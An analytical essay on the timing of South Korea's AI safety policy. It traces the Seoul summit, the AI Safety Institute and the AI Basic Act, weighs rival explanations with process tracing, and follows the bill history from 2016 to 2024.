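# Why South Korea built AI safety institutions when it did: the Seoul summit, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Basic Act

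## What changed in South Korea, and four explanations of the timing

South Korea regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Basic Act, a framework law that supports the AI industry and also places duties on companies that supply certain kinds of AI system. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. A month before the vote, the government had opened the Korean AI Safety Institute, which studies and evaluates AI risks. In May 2024, it had hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom. This was the second in a series of international meetings on the safety of advanced AI, after one in Britain in 2023.

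For years before that, Korean AI policy had consisted of support for industry and ethics guidance that companies could ignore without legal penalty. Lawmakers first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but no law followed for four years. Then the summit, the institute and the law all came within about eight months.

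| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | An earlier AI bill is before the National Assembly; it lapses in May 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom hold the AI Seoul Summit; the science minister announces a safety institute |
| 27 November 2024 | The Korean AI Safety Institute opens |
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act enters into force |

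The Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The vote came during a constitutional crisis, after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December and the Assembly had impeached him for it. The law professor Kyoungjin Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, stresses that both main parties backed the Act despite the turmoil. But the two parties' policy chiefs had already agreed on the bill on 13 November, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* recorded at the time, and the responsible committee had cleared it on 26 November, the day before the institute opened. So the crisis might have stopped the law, but it cannot explain the law's timing.

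### Actors and terms

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) promotes the AI industry and also administers the Act, so it supervises the same companies it supports. The National Assembly has a single chamber, and pending bills lapse when its four-year term ends. The earlier AI bill lapsed at the end of May 2024, about a week after the summit. The safety institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body based in Daejeon. The President chairs the National AI Committee, which started work in September 2024 and later gained a legal basis under the Act. The Act was amended two days before it took effect, and in the version the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) now administers, the committee has become the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

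Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, lawmakers who want to regulate such models look for something they can measure, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives the Korean threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and systems above it are usually called high-performance AI. An idealised data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would reach that threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The threshold is a cumulative total, although some accounts of the Korean rules treat it as a number of operations per second.

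### Three outcomes, and whether they amount to a shift

It is tempting to treat Korean AI safety policy as one thing with one cause. At least three separate things happened.

One is a set of rules for high-impact AI, a category based on what people use a system for. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed fields. These include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, medical devices, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, decisions about public services and the assessment of pupils, and the government can add more by decree. The definition does not depend on a model's size, so even a small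 model that scores loan applicants can fall under these rules.

Article 32 of the Act sets duties for frontier models based on their size, regardless of the field in which they are used. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview for the Stimson Center in Washington, that one system can fall under both regimes. A very large model that screens job applicants would be an example.

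The AI Safety Institute opened a month before the Act passed, though Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis. The institute does not regulate anyone. On opening day, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised that it would collaborate with companies and leave regulation to others, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

The separation matters because a cause that explains one outcome may not explain another. A summit about frontier models could plausibly lead to an institute and a compute threshold, but it is much harder to see how it would lead to a rule about loan decisions. Anger over discriminatory hiring software might well lead to a rule about hiring, but it would give no one a reason to set a compute threshold.

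All this assumes that something changed, but most of the Act seems to promote industry. Lawmakers often put the share at 80 to 90%, as Lee reports, and the table of contents supports them. In the official headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), one chapter covers research support, training data, help for small firms and start-ups, recruitment of specialists, industrial clusters and data centres. Six of the 43 articles, numbers 31 to 36, deal with companies' own conduct. Counting articles is a crude method, since a single duty can cost a company more than several support schemes bring in. Still, when the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it also put national competitiveness first and presented risk prevention as a companion to it.

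South Korea continued to promote AI, with more money and a firmer legal basis, and added safety measures. "Shift" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that the country turned away from promotion, though it fits in the narrower sense that some voluntary duties became law. There is little sign that the country's attitude to promotion changed, so an explanation only has to account for when the safety measures were added.

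### Diplomatic hosting

Charles Mok (2026) offers one explanation in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*. He writes that South Korea seemed to have caught the "AI safety bug" after hosting the Seoul summit, and that its politicians felt they had to do something quickly to be at the forefront. Mok is a critic of the Act, and he makes the remark in passing in an opinion piece, without citing any documents, but it can still be developed into a serious explanation.

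A government that hosts a summit needs something to announce by a fixed day, with other governments watching. Officials who have long wanted an institute then have a deadline and an argument that the budget office will find hard to refuse. After the summit, the host would lose face by dropping its public promises. The institute's dates fit this explanation very well. Science minister Lee Jong-ho announced it on 22 May 2024, at a press briefing after the summit's ministerial session (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). Six months later, The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) described the opening as a follow-up to the summit.

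If hosting was the cause, no firm plan for an institute should predate November 2023, when the British summit ended with South Korea named as the next host. Ministry papers from the following months should describe the institute as something to announce at the Seoul summit. AI bills that lawmakers filed after May 2024 should contain phrases from that summit's declarations that older bills lack. It would count heavily against this explanation if bills from before the hosting decision contained the same kind of safety duties, or if institutes opened at the same pace in countries that hosted no summit.

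The summit explains the timing of the law less well. On 16 April 2024, five weeks before the summit, the science ministry convened a panel of 20 legal experts to study the European Union's AI Act, and some at the meeting called for the pending Korean bill to pass within the session. They argued that companies needed certainty before they invested, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. A government eager to impress its guests would have wanted the law passed by 21 May, but the bill had not passed by the summit, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted in its account of the event. The summit could still have influenced the new Assembly that convened at the end of the month, but the order of events alone can't show that, and evidence from after May would be needed.

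### Domestic champions

Domestic champions are the large Korean companies that build their own AI models, such as Naver, LG, SK Telecom and Samsung. On this explanation, the rules came when these companies wanted them, or at least stopped minding them. A company might want regulation because it prefers a mild law now to a harsh one after a scandal, because it is holding back investment until it knows the rules, or because it expects the rules to burden foreign competitors more than itself.

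There is some evidence for each motive. Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reports that industry welcomed the end of legal uncertainty when the bill cleared its last committee in December 2024. Lawmakers had by then removed a section on prohibited kinds of AI, after companies complained of excessive regulation. The Act also requires large overseas providers without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, which Mok sees as part of a longer Korean habit of protectionist lawmaking. The champions also took part in the summit, where Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research and Samsung Electronics all signed a corporate pledge that included cooperation with AI safety institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*.

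Most of this evidence, though, concerns the law's content rather than its timing. The deletion of the prohibited-AI section shows that companies could change the text, but not that they wanted a law more in December 2024 than in December 2022. A company that praises a bill about to pass may just be relieved that it is no worse. The explanation needs a dated submission from Naver, Samsung or a trade association asking for the law before the parties made their deal, and some reason why the companies' interests had changed by 2024. A record of the same companies lobbying for delay throughout that year would refute it.

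Complaints from start-ups do not settle whether industry made the law. The Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in late 2025, and 98% had no system in place to comply. But start-ups are not champions, and a law that Samsung can afford to comply with and a ten-person company cannot might still suit Samsung. However, Mok also reports that local companies see themselves as carrying a heavier burden than foreign ones, which is hard to reconcile with a law designed to protect them.

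### Frontier ambitions

In the third explanation, the state moves first. South Korean governments want the country to rank among the top three AI powers, after the United States and China, a goal officials call "AI G3". Vice-minister Kang Do-hyun used the slogan at the panel in April 2024. When the Act passed, science minister Yoo Sang-im called it a milestone on the way to becoming "one of the world's top three AI powers", according to the English version quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *South Korea's AI Framework Act*.

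The best explanation of how this ambition leads to safety rules is that they come as part of a package. A country that means to build frontier models needs data centres, training data, foreign partners and large private investment, and a framework law can provide a basis for all of these. Safety institutions make the package respectable abroad and give the state people who can evaluate advanced models, which is useful if it hopes to have its own. Individual politicians had narrower versions of the same motive. Jo Incheol, an opposition lawmaker from Gwangju whose first bill contributed to the Act, welcomed its passage as a boost for Gwangju as an AI hub city, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*.

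If this explanation is right, the safety provisions and the money should appear in the same strategy papers and budget rounds. Concrete plans for national models or computing centres should come before or alongside the safety measures. The officials who drafted the frontier duties would have considered how those duties would affect future Korean models. The explanation is doubtful if the frontier plans took shape only after December 2024, or if the safety clauses entered the bill over the objections of the officials in charge of industrial strategy.

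This explanation fits almost any date, because the ambition existed before the summit and still exists. A minister who mentions the top three in every speech will also mention it in the speech about the AI Basic Act, so the mention is little evidence that the ambition led to the Act. The ambition is a good explanation for the six-sevenths of the Act that doesn't concern duties, but a weaker one for the seventh that does.

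### Foreign pressure

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's decision makes other governments more likely to make the same one. A stronger state may demand the policy, economic competition may reward it, officials may study it abroad and conclude that it works, or they may copy respected countries without checking whether it works. The phrase "foreign pressure" doesn't distinguish between these. For South Korea, it helps to separate direct pressure, market access and imitation, because they involve different countries and can favor opposite policies.

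Direct pressure means that a foreign government or company asks for something and threatens consequences for refusal. The visible pressure from the United States, the most obvious candidate as South Korea's military ally and the home of the largest AI companies, has been against regulation. The U.S. Commercial Service, which helps American exporters, described the Act as an opportunity and a potential regulatory challenge for American AI firms, and invited them to send comments to the science ministry. Mok expects the law to displease Washington while the two countries negotiate over tariffs. Such pressure could explain soft rules or late enforcement. Attributing the rules' existence to direct pressure would require a record of a foreign government asking Seoul for an institute or a law during 2023 or 2024.

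One explanation is market access for Korean companies that sell abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies AI in the European market, so a Korean exporter has to meet it whatever Korean law requires. If Korean law resembles European law, the exporter can comply once for both. Scholars call the spread of European rules through market access the Brussels effect. When the institute opened, Kim Myung-joo said he wanted to make sure that Korean AI companies met no obstacles when they expanded abroad, and that he hoped the Korean Act would be compatible with the European one.

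Observers disagree about how much of the Act this explains. Caitlin Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, finds European influence in the way the Act sorts AI by risk and in its provisions on human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. Seth Hays, a consultant she interviewed, denies that there was a Brussels effect. In his view, the Korean law deals with immediate domestic worries, such as the labelling of AI-generated content, and avoids European over-regulation. His argument shows that the Korean Act is lighter, but not that the drafters ignored Europe, because a government can want compatibility while regulating as little as compatibility allows. The section on prohibited AI, for example, probably came from Europe, since prohibited uses are the top tier of the EU's scheme, but Korean companies then had it struck out.

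Asia Business Daily wrote that the Korean bill gained momentum after the EU made progress on its own Act in 2023, which roughly fits the market-access explanation. But the first Korean bill dates from July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed its Act, so Europe may have revived and reshaped the Korean effort but cannot have started it.

One explanation is imitation, which does not depend on costs or exports. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, Japan had followed, and by May 2024 the Korean press was calling such institutes a global trend. When the science ministry announced the vote on the Act, it cited the American executive order on AI of October 2023 and the EU Act as precedents, and took pride in South Korea being the second in the world with such a law. If South Korea was imitating others, we would expect copied details,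 such as the same name for the institute, a similar list of tasks, or a compute threshold that drafters took from a foreign text without doing any calculations for Korean models. We would also expect the ministry's files to contain records of study trips and comparison tables. A Korean design that predated the foreign examples it supposedly copied would be evidence against imitation.

If South Korea copied other governments, it can hardly have done so because of their results. In December 2024 the British institute was about a year old, and none of the obligations in the EU's AI Act applied yet.

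### Two rivals

The four explanations leave out two obvious possibilities, either of which might do better than all of them on some outcome.

One explanation is domestic rights politics. In 2021 the chatbot iLuda produced abusive language, and its developer withdrew it within two weeks of launch. In 2024 Telegram users made sexually explicit deepfakes, mostly of underage girls. Police received 921 reports of deepfake sex crimes between January and October of that year and arrested 474 people, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*. A legislature under public pressure over such scandals would have had a reason to act that was unrelated to summits or exports. This explanation predicts the labelling duty for AI-generated content and the high-impact rules on hiring and lending, along with speeches and petitions on the same concerns. It does not explain the compute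 threshold. It helps explain the institute a little, since deepfakes were among the first subjects that Kim planned to evaluate.

Rights politics can also explain delay. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, recalls that the earlier bill followed the principle "permit first, regulate later", and that worries about generative AI and deepfakes kept it from passing. If so, the same worries first blocked a permissive bill and later helped a somewhat stricter one pass. But rights groups later criticised the Act as too weak, so their influence had limits.

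The other rival explanation is the shock of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It introduced the public and politicians everywhere to capable AI at about the same time. This complicates every theory of diffusion, because if twenty governments react to one event, their laws will cluster in time as if they had copied each other. If the shock explains the timing, the number of bills and parliamentary questions about AI should have jumped during 2023, both in South Korea and in comparable countries. The shock cannot explain the 2020 bill, which came before it. It makes a law in the years after 2022 more likely, but does little to explain why the law passed in December 2024 rather than December 2023.

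### How to test explanations of a single case

Statistics are of little help with one country and one sequence of events, so political scientists use process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines this as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. The investigator works out what each explanation implies about particular steps (who wrote what, when and why) and then checks the evidence.

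Some successful predictions support an explanation more strongly than others. Stephen Van Evera (1997) grades predictions on two scales in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*. A prediction is certain if it must hold for the explanation to be true, and unique if no other explanation predicts the same thing. He derives four kinds of test from these scales.

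A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. An explanation has to pass its hoop tests to survive, but gains little by passing. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect who was out of the state that day cannot be guilty, but being in the state is only weak evidence of guilt because a few million other people were there too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding the gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but one seen without it could still be guilty. A prediction that is both certain and unique provides a doubly decisive test, such as security camera footage of bank robbers' faces. A prediction that is neither provides only a straw-in-the-wind test, and Van Evera concedes that most predictions in political science are of this kind. Collier, who adapts a version of the scheme by Andrew Bennett, adds that the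 boundaries between the tests are a rule of thumb and that the same fact can serve as a different test depending on how one words the hypothesis.

The hosting explanation of the institute fails a hoop test if South Korea made a firm decision to found the institute before it knew that it would host the summit. If the decision came later, the imitation explanation passes too, because Britain announced its own institute at the summit where South Korea was named the next host. The date alone therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. A memo from early 2024 in which officials proposed an institute because they needed something to announce at the summit would be smoking-gun evidence for the hosting explanation. Failure to find such a memo would be only weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence against it, since ministries do not publish most of their memos.

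Some methodologists quantify this with Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in an explanation. They multiply the initial probability of each explanation by its likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and then divide each product by the sum of all the products. This table shows the calculation for the case in which the memo does turn up, and every number in it is invented.

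| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of the memo | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic hosting | 25% | 0.8 | 0.200 | 53% |
| Domestic champions | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 20% |
| Frontier ambitions | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 13% |
| Foreign pressure | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 13% |

The products add up to 0.375, and 0.200 divided by 0.375 is about 0.53. So one fairly good piece of evidence raises the probability of the hosting explanation from 25% to about 53%. A second, independent piece with the same likelihoods would raise it to about 79%. Five newspaper stories that all rest on one ministry press release are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

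If a thorough search of the files found no memo, the likelihoods would become 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and the probability that hosting was the cause would fall to 8%. The drop is this large because the calculation assumes an 80% chance that such a memo would exist and be found if hosting was the cause. Anyone who thinks ministries rarely write such things down should use a lower figure, which would make the drop smaller.

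A more basic difficulty is that the arithmetic assumes exactly one of the four explanations is true. Sherry Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science, and the Korean case seems to be a good example of explanations that are compatible. Two causes can operate side by side, so that proof of one is no evidence against the other. They can also depend on each other. The government may have wanted an institute because Britain had one, and founded it in 2024 because the summit supplied a deadline. In that case, the memo would be what we'd expect if both explanations were true, and it shouldn't lower the probability of imitation. The table lowers it anyway because its last column has to add up to 100%.

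## 2016 to 2023: industrial promotion, voluntary ethics and the first AI bill

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game go. Go is popular in South Korea, Lee had been a dominant player for over a decade, and few people thought a computer could beat him yet. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, counts the match among the main triggers of the country's debate about AI. It adds that the match left the public more fascinated than afraid, and that officials expressed the same optimism in the policy papers that followed.

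In December 2016 a group of ministries published a master plan for an "intelligent information society", which treated AI as one of several technologies meant to modernise the economy. One of the plan's main tasks was to develop an ethical and legal framework. In 2018 the science ministry and two partner bodies issued Korea's first official principles in this field, under the headings publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency.

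The government had used ethics to support industrial policy before. In 2007 it drafted a Robot Ethics Charter, hoping that an ethical foundation would help the Korean robot industry grow, but it never adopted the charter.

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019 was the first government programme to deal specifically with AI's effects on society. Its slogan was "Beyond IT Power towards AI Power", and it aimed to invigorate the economy and solve social problems. The ministries also said that South Korea should set standards for trustworthy AI in line with global norms, but put off deciding what those standards would contain. An expert group then compared Korean and foreign principles and consulted interested parties for a year.

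All ministries jointly issued the resulting ethical standards on 23 December 2020. The standards contained three principles and ten requirements, and had no legal force. Park and colleagues find the requirements conventional, and think the open concern for industry set the document apart. Its stated aim was "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors", without constraints on research or unfair burdens on companies.

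South Korea also took prominent roles in AI diplomacy in these years. It chaired the expert group that drafted the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, and in 2020 it organised a regional consultation with UNESCO on AI ethics. None of this led to binding rules at home. Park and colleagues explain that the international texts also relied on voluntary compliance, so they put little pressure on Korean policy, and that Korean representatives could use the meetings to voice doubts about early regulation. This is a mild reason to doubt that hosting the Seoul summit explains when the country built its AI safety institutions, although none of these earlier meetings had the publicity of a summit.

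### A chatbot scandal and the framing of risk

In the same month that the ministries issued their standards, the start-up ScatterLab launched iLuda, a chatbot whose abusive replies soon became a national scandal. The company had trained its language model on real conversations. The chatbot replied with whole sentences picked from a database of messages by women in their twenties, so it could also disclose private details.

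In April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, fined ScatterLab for taking messages from users of its other services without proper consent. Korean law allows disguised personal data to be used for scientific research, but the regulator found that ScatterLab had done too little to disguise the data, and that sending people's sentences out through a chatbot was not research. According to Park and colleagues, this was the first time Korean authorities had punished a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law.

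The government kept relying on self-regulation after the scandal. In May 2021 it announced a strategy to put the ethical standards into practice through education for citizens and researchers, a checklist for developers and users, and a public forum. The same month, 120 civil society groups called for an AI law with a national supervisor, risk assessments and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. Byoung-il Oh, who heads the digital rights group Jinbonet, describes this campaign in an article for APC, an international network of such groups.

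Oh's examples illustrate what Korean critics meant by AI risk. Public institutions had bought recruitment software without properly checking how well it worked. Two ministries had given a private company the facial recognition data of 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, to improve airport immigration checks. In February 2023 the competition authority fined Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, for rigging its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favour its own taxis. In each case the harm was to identifiable people or competitors, and fairly ordinary software could cause it.

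Lawmakers knew of the idea that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2023 the National Assembly's research service published a briefing on AI fairness and accountability, *인공지능의 FATE* (2023), which mentioned the statement in which Sam Altman, Bill Gates and others ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the briefing took its evidence of growing danger from a database of AI incidents and controversies, where reports had risen from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. In November, eleven days after the first AI safety summit ended, the National Assembly Library issued a fact book on very large models, *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* (2023). It referred in general terms to unpredictable dangers and specifically named false answers, breaches of privacy and copyright, and cybercrime.

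By mid-2023, the National Assembly's reading material covered extinction risk, but that risk had not become the reason for regulating AI. This makes the later duty for frontier models harder to explain by domestic debate alone.

### Korean language models and their makers

Korean companies started building large language models in these years. In May 2021, Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). LG announced EXAONE, with about 300 billion, that December. Both had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020 with 175 billion.

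Korean models of the time were still far below the scale at which the AI Basic Act now imposes its frontier duties. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or short fragment of text. A model of HyperCLOVA's size would have needed to train on about 80 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whereas GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion. A compute threshold at that level would have covered no Korean model, so the companies had little reason to fear or ask for one.

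Oh writes that industry and its allies in the conservative press opposed AI regulation altogether. They argued that the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that South Korea should build up its own industry first. Companies also had their own ethics codes. Kakao published a charter in January 2018 and Samsung published principles in 2019. Naver followed in February 2021, shortly after the iLuda scandal, then SK Telecom in May 2021 and LG in August 2022. Park and colleagues note that such codes closely resemble official guidance, and take this as a sign of the government's influence over the industry.

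Oh opposes these companies and treats them as a bloc, so his account is weak evidence about Naver or LG in particular. But Park and colleagues, who are academics, also report industry opposition to strict duties. To account for the law of December 2024, the champions explanation needs evidence that the companies changed their minds after 2023.

### European categories in Korean bills

AI bills began slightly before July 2020, the date the OECD gives. Park and colleagues list six technology bills from the Assembly that sat until May 2020, including two from September and November 2019 that were specifically about promoting AI. All six lapsed. The July 2020 bill began a longer series in the next Assembly. Yang Seung-yub's study of the Act's treatment of social security, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), counts thirteen bills for a basic AI law in that Assembly.

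Korean AI bills began to shift toward regulation in 2021. In April the European Commission proposed its AI Act, with heavy duties for a list of high-risk uses. A Korean bill of 19 July still followed the pattern of earlier bills. Nearly three quarters of it dealt with developing and using AI, and developers only had to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, with no penalty if they didn't. On 24 November lawmakers introduced an Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, which provided for a category of high-risk AI, a committee to deliberate on it, duties for companies and rights for users.

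The bill's categories seem to come from the EU's list. They covered human life, biometric identification, infrastructure, hiring, essential services, criminal investigation, and immigration and asylum, and all but the vague entry on human life have a counterpart in the EU's list. Some could also have had Korean origins, since the airport data scandal would be reason enough to worry about immigration systems. But the entry on essential services groups emergency services with loan ratings, as the EU's list does, and someone starting from Korean complaints probably wouldn't have paired them.

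This is the sort of copied detail that the imitation explanation predicts, and it appeared two years before the first safety summit. In *Korea's New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano deny that the 2024 Act derives from EU law, and point out that South Korea was the first country to pass a law on cloud computing, in 2015. South Korea's habit of legislating early could explain why lawmakers wanted an AI law, but not the contents of this list.

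In 2022 another bill kept the high-risk category but weakened the obligations attached to it. It required operators only to notify users and made the government responsible for building the infrastructure of trust. The bill also made "permit first, regulate later" a basic principle of AI policy. Under this principle, companies may put a technology on the market without waiting for rules, and the state deals with harmful effects as they appear. The wording came from Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation of 2018, which applies to new technologies and products in general.

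### The merged bill of February 2023

In September 2022 the government announced plans for a framework act on AI as part of a wider digital strategy. On 14 February 2023 a bill that merged seven earlier ones was approved at the committee stage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, the bill allowed companies to develop AI without prior government approval and provided for a national AI plan and an AI committee.

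According to the law professor Sangchul Park's *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), the bill required companies that supplied "high-risk domain" AI to tell users that a product or service relied on it, and to take measures to ensure that the AI was trustworthy and safe. The table places his summary of the bill's domains between the November 2021 list and the list in the eventual Act.

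| Field | Bill of November 2021 | Merged bill, February 2023 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, water and transport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear facilities | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Health care and medical devices | Only as "human life" | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric analysis | Identification generally | In investigations or arrests | In criminal investigations |
| Hiring and lending | Yes | As judging or scoring that affects individual rights | Yes |
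| Decisions by public bodies | Investigation and prosecution | Decisions that affect citizens | Decisions about public services |
| Immigration and asylum | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Assessment of pupils | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The merged bill is much closer to the Act than to the 2021 bill. It dropped immigration, added nuclear facilities and medical devices, and limited biometric analysis to police work. In 2024 lawmakers renamed the category covering these uses and described some of them more precisely, but the basic design was ready in February 2023. The Act's official title also has a precedent in a July 2021 bill on promoting AI and creating a "trust foundation".

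It is less clear how strict the merged bill was. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* calls its notice and certification requirements stringent, but also wrongly says the Assembly passed the bill. Oh says the bill did not oblige companies to control risk, penalize them or require remedies for people harmed. Park's summary contradicts him on the obligations. Perhaps Oh saw little value in a safety duty that carried no penalty, which would be a fair criticism.

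Outsiders could not easily settle the matter, because the original text was still not public when Park and colleagues wrote their history. None of these accounts mentions a compute threshold, a special duty for the largest models or a safety institute. A few summaries could have left such provisions out, but observers who described an AI committee would probably have mentioned an institute too.

A rival bill with a published text also relied on existing categories of high-risk AI, although ChatGPT had given lawmakers a new reason to regulate. Its sponsors introduced it on 28 February 2023, two weeks after the merged bill advanced, and their opening statement emphasized ChatGPT's first million users. Yet the high-risk list in the translation, Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), is the one from November 2021. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to assess risks to life and safety,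 keep records, arrange human oversight and strengthen cybersecurity. Users could have demanded explanations and taken disputes to a mediation committee. All these duties depended on what the AI was used for.

### The Human Rights Commission's opinion and the stalemate

In July 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that can advise the government but not overrule it, asked for a bill closer to the EU's. Park reports that it wanted a wider high-risk list, rules that applied before high-risk systems reached the market, and powers to suspend them. It also asked for human rights impact assessments, an independent regulator and stronger remedies for users, and wanted "permit first, regulate later" removed. The Commission had a point, because requiring safety measures for high-risk AI while promising to regulate only afterwards gives companies conflicting instructions.

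Critics on the industry side thought the bill was already too close to the EU's approach. Park argued in the newspaper *JoongAng* in December 2023 that the EU's model was the wrong answer. In his academic article, he objects that it imposes the same duties on very different systems. He argues that a self-driving lift needs to be safe and hiring software needs to be fair, but European law requires each to be both simply because they use AI. He would prefer separate rules for each kind of harm.

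Government agencies also took different approaches to AI. According to Oh, the science ministry continued to pursue legislation meant mainly to foster the industry. At a conference in June 2023, the privacy regulator's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, proposed principles in place of detailed rules, with requirements that varied by risk, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2023) reported in *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*.

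Park and colleagues attribute the bill's failure to opposition from two sides. Industry objected to the duties for high-risk AI and civil society to the permissive principle, so any concession to one would have made the bill worse for the other. Delay also suited both. Without a law, companies could continue to regulate themselves. Civil society groups had been drafting their own bill, which they discussed at a forum on 22 November 2023 and planned to take to the next Assembly, to be elected in April 2024. The only deadline that could force a compromise on the merged bill was the end of the Assembly's term, when the bill lapsed.

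An outside event such as the Seoul summit can sometimes break a deadlock over a nearly finished bill, though a new Assembly might have been enough on its own.

### What existed before the first safety summit

When Britain held its summit in November 2023, Korean lawmakers had been working on rules for high-risk AI for almost two years, and the merged bill contained most of the fields that the Act now lists. They did this work before South Korea knew it would host a summit, so hosting cannot have been the source of the high-impact rules, although it might have sped up their passage. The rules more likely came from the European draft of 2021, which gave lawmakers worried by the iLuda scandal a list to adapt.

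The same reasoning does not rule out hosting the summit as a partial cause of the frontier duty or the institute. Neither measure appears in accounts of the merged bill, and the foreign examples of both date from autumn 2023, when the American executive order set reporting duties for models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and Britain created its institute. A Korean lawmaker could have invented either measure in February 2023, but had no government's example to copy. Both ideas seem to have entered Korean policy after that autumn, when South Korea was preparing to host the next summit.

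## November 2023 to May 2024: from Bletchley Park to the Seoul summit

On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the first summit, Britain's technology minister, Michelle Donelan, told delegates at Bletchley Park that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). President Yoon's office confirmed South Korea's role the same day, as The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023) reported. Both governments had their statements ready, so they must have agreed beforehand, probably in October. A Korean plan for a safety institute would therefore have to date from before late October 2023 to prove that the idea came before the hosting role.

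It is unclear who suggested South Korea as a host. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the science ministry's account of the trip, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance at the first AI Safety Summit* (2023). The account does not mention who made the suggestion, and it presents the role as a sign of Korea's standing as a "global powerhouse" in very large AI models. The science ministry would probably have written much the same if it had lobbied for the role. The delegation also used its meetings in Britain to seek support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, so the government was interested in hosting international events.

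South Korea first agreed to host a small event. Officials described a "mini virtual summit", a teleconference to check what countries had done since Bletchley and to prepare the second full summit in France. By April 2024 the plan had grown to an online session for leaders and a day of talks between ministers in Seoul.

### Yoon's digital diplomacy

Yoon had been calling for international rules on digital technology for over a year. Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* traces the campaign to a "New York initiative" in September 2022 and a "Paris initiative" in June 2023, both announced on foreign trips. In September 2023 his government published a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter for digital technology in general, with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity.

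Yoon and his science minister, Lee Jong-ho, both presented the charter at the Bletchley summit. Lee also called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations (The Korea Times, 2023), and Yoon offered to support one. The UN body that South Korea proposed had little in common with the national testing institutes that Britain and the United States presented at the summit.

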